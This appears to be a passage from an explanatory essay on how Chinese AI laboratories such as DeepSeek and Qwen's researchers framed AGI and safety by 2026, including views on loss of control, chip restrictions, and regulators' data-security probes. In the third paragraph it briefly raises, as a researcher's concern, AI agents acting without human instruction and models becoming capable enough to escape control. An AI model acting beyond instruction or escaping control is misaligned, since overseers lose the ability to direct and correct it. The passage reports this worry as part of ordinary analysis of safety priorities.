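Liang Wenfeng did not have to define AGI for Dark Waves in 2023. Three years later, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally took it to mean a system "smart enough to do human work", and treated it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is easier to connect to a business than a human-like mind would be, but it is broad, since "human work" could mean answering customers' emails or running a hospital. By then, DeepSeek considered it essential for AGI to handle images and sound as well as text. This fits Liang's original plan to add vision after language, but is hard to reconcile with his idea that thinking might be nothing more than language.

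The same laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules. Graylin reported that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Several people told him that American chip restrictions made things worse by leaving less computing power for testing. Testing does need chips, but any company that wanted more chips would have reason to make this argument, and it might not use the extra ones for safety.

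In January, Lin Junyang expected future systems to act without waiting for a person's instruction, and he considered this a bigger risk than bad content. He compared the task to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. Lin Yonghua had asked similar questions in 2023, but they were more urgent now that companies were selling agents that carried out tasks. The commercial history since 2023 can't settle whether either of them was right to worry, because a company can go public or run out of money without its models ever being capable enough to escape control.

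Regulators were still looking into data security in 2026. On 7 October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* that Chinese agencies had opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek. The investigations could delay Moonshot's Hong Kong listing, which it was aiming for in the first quarter of 2027.
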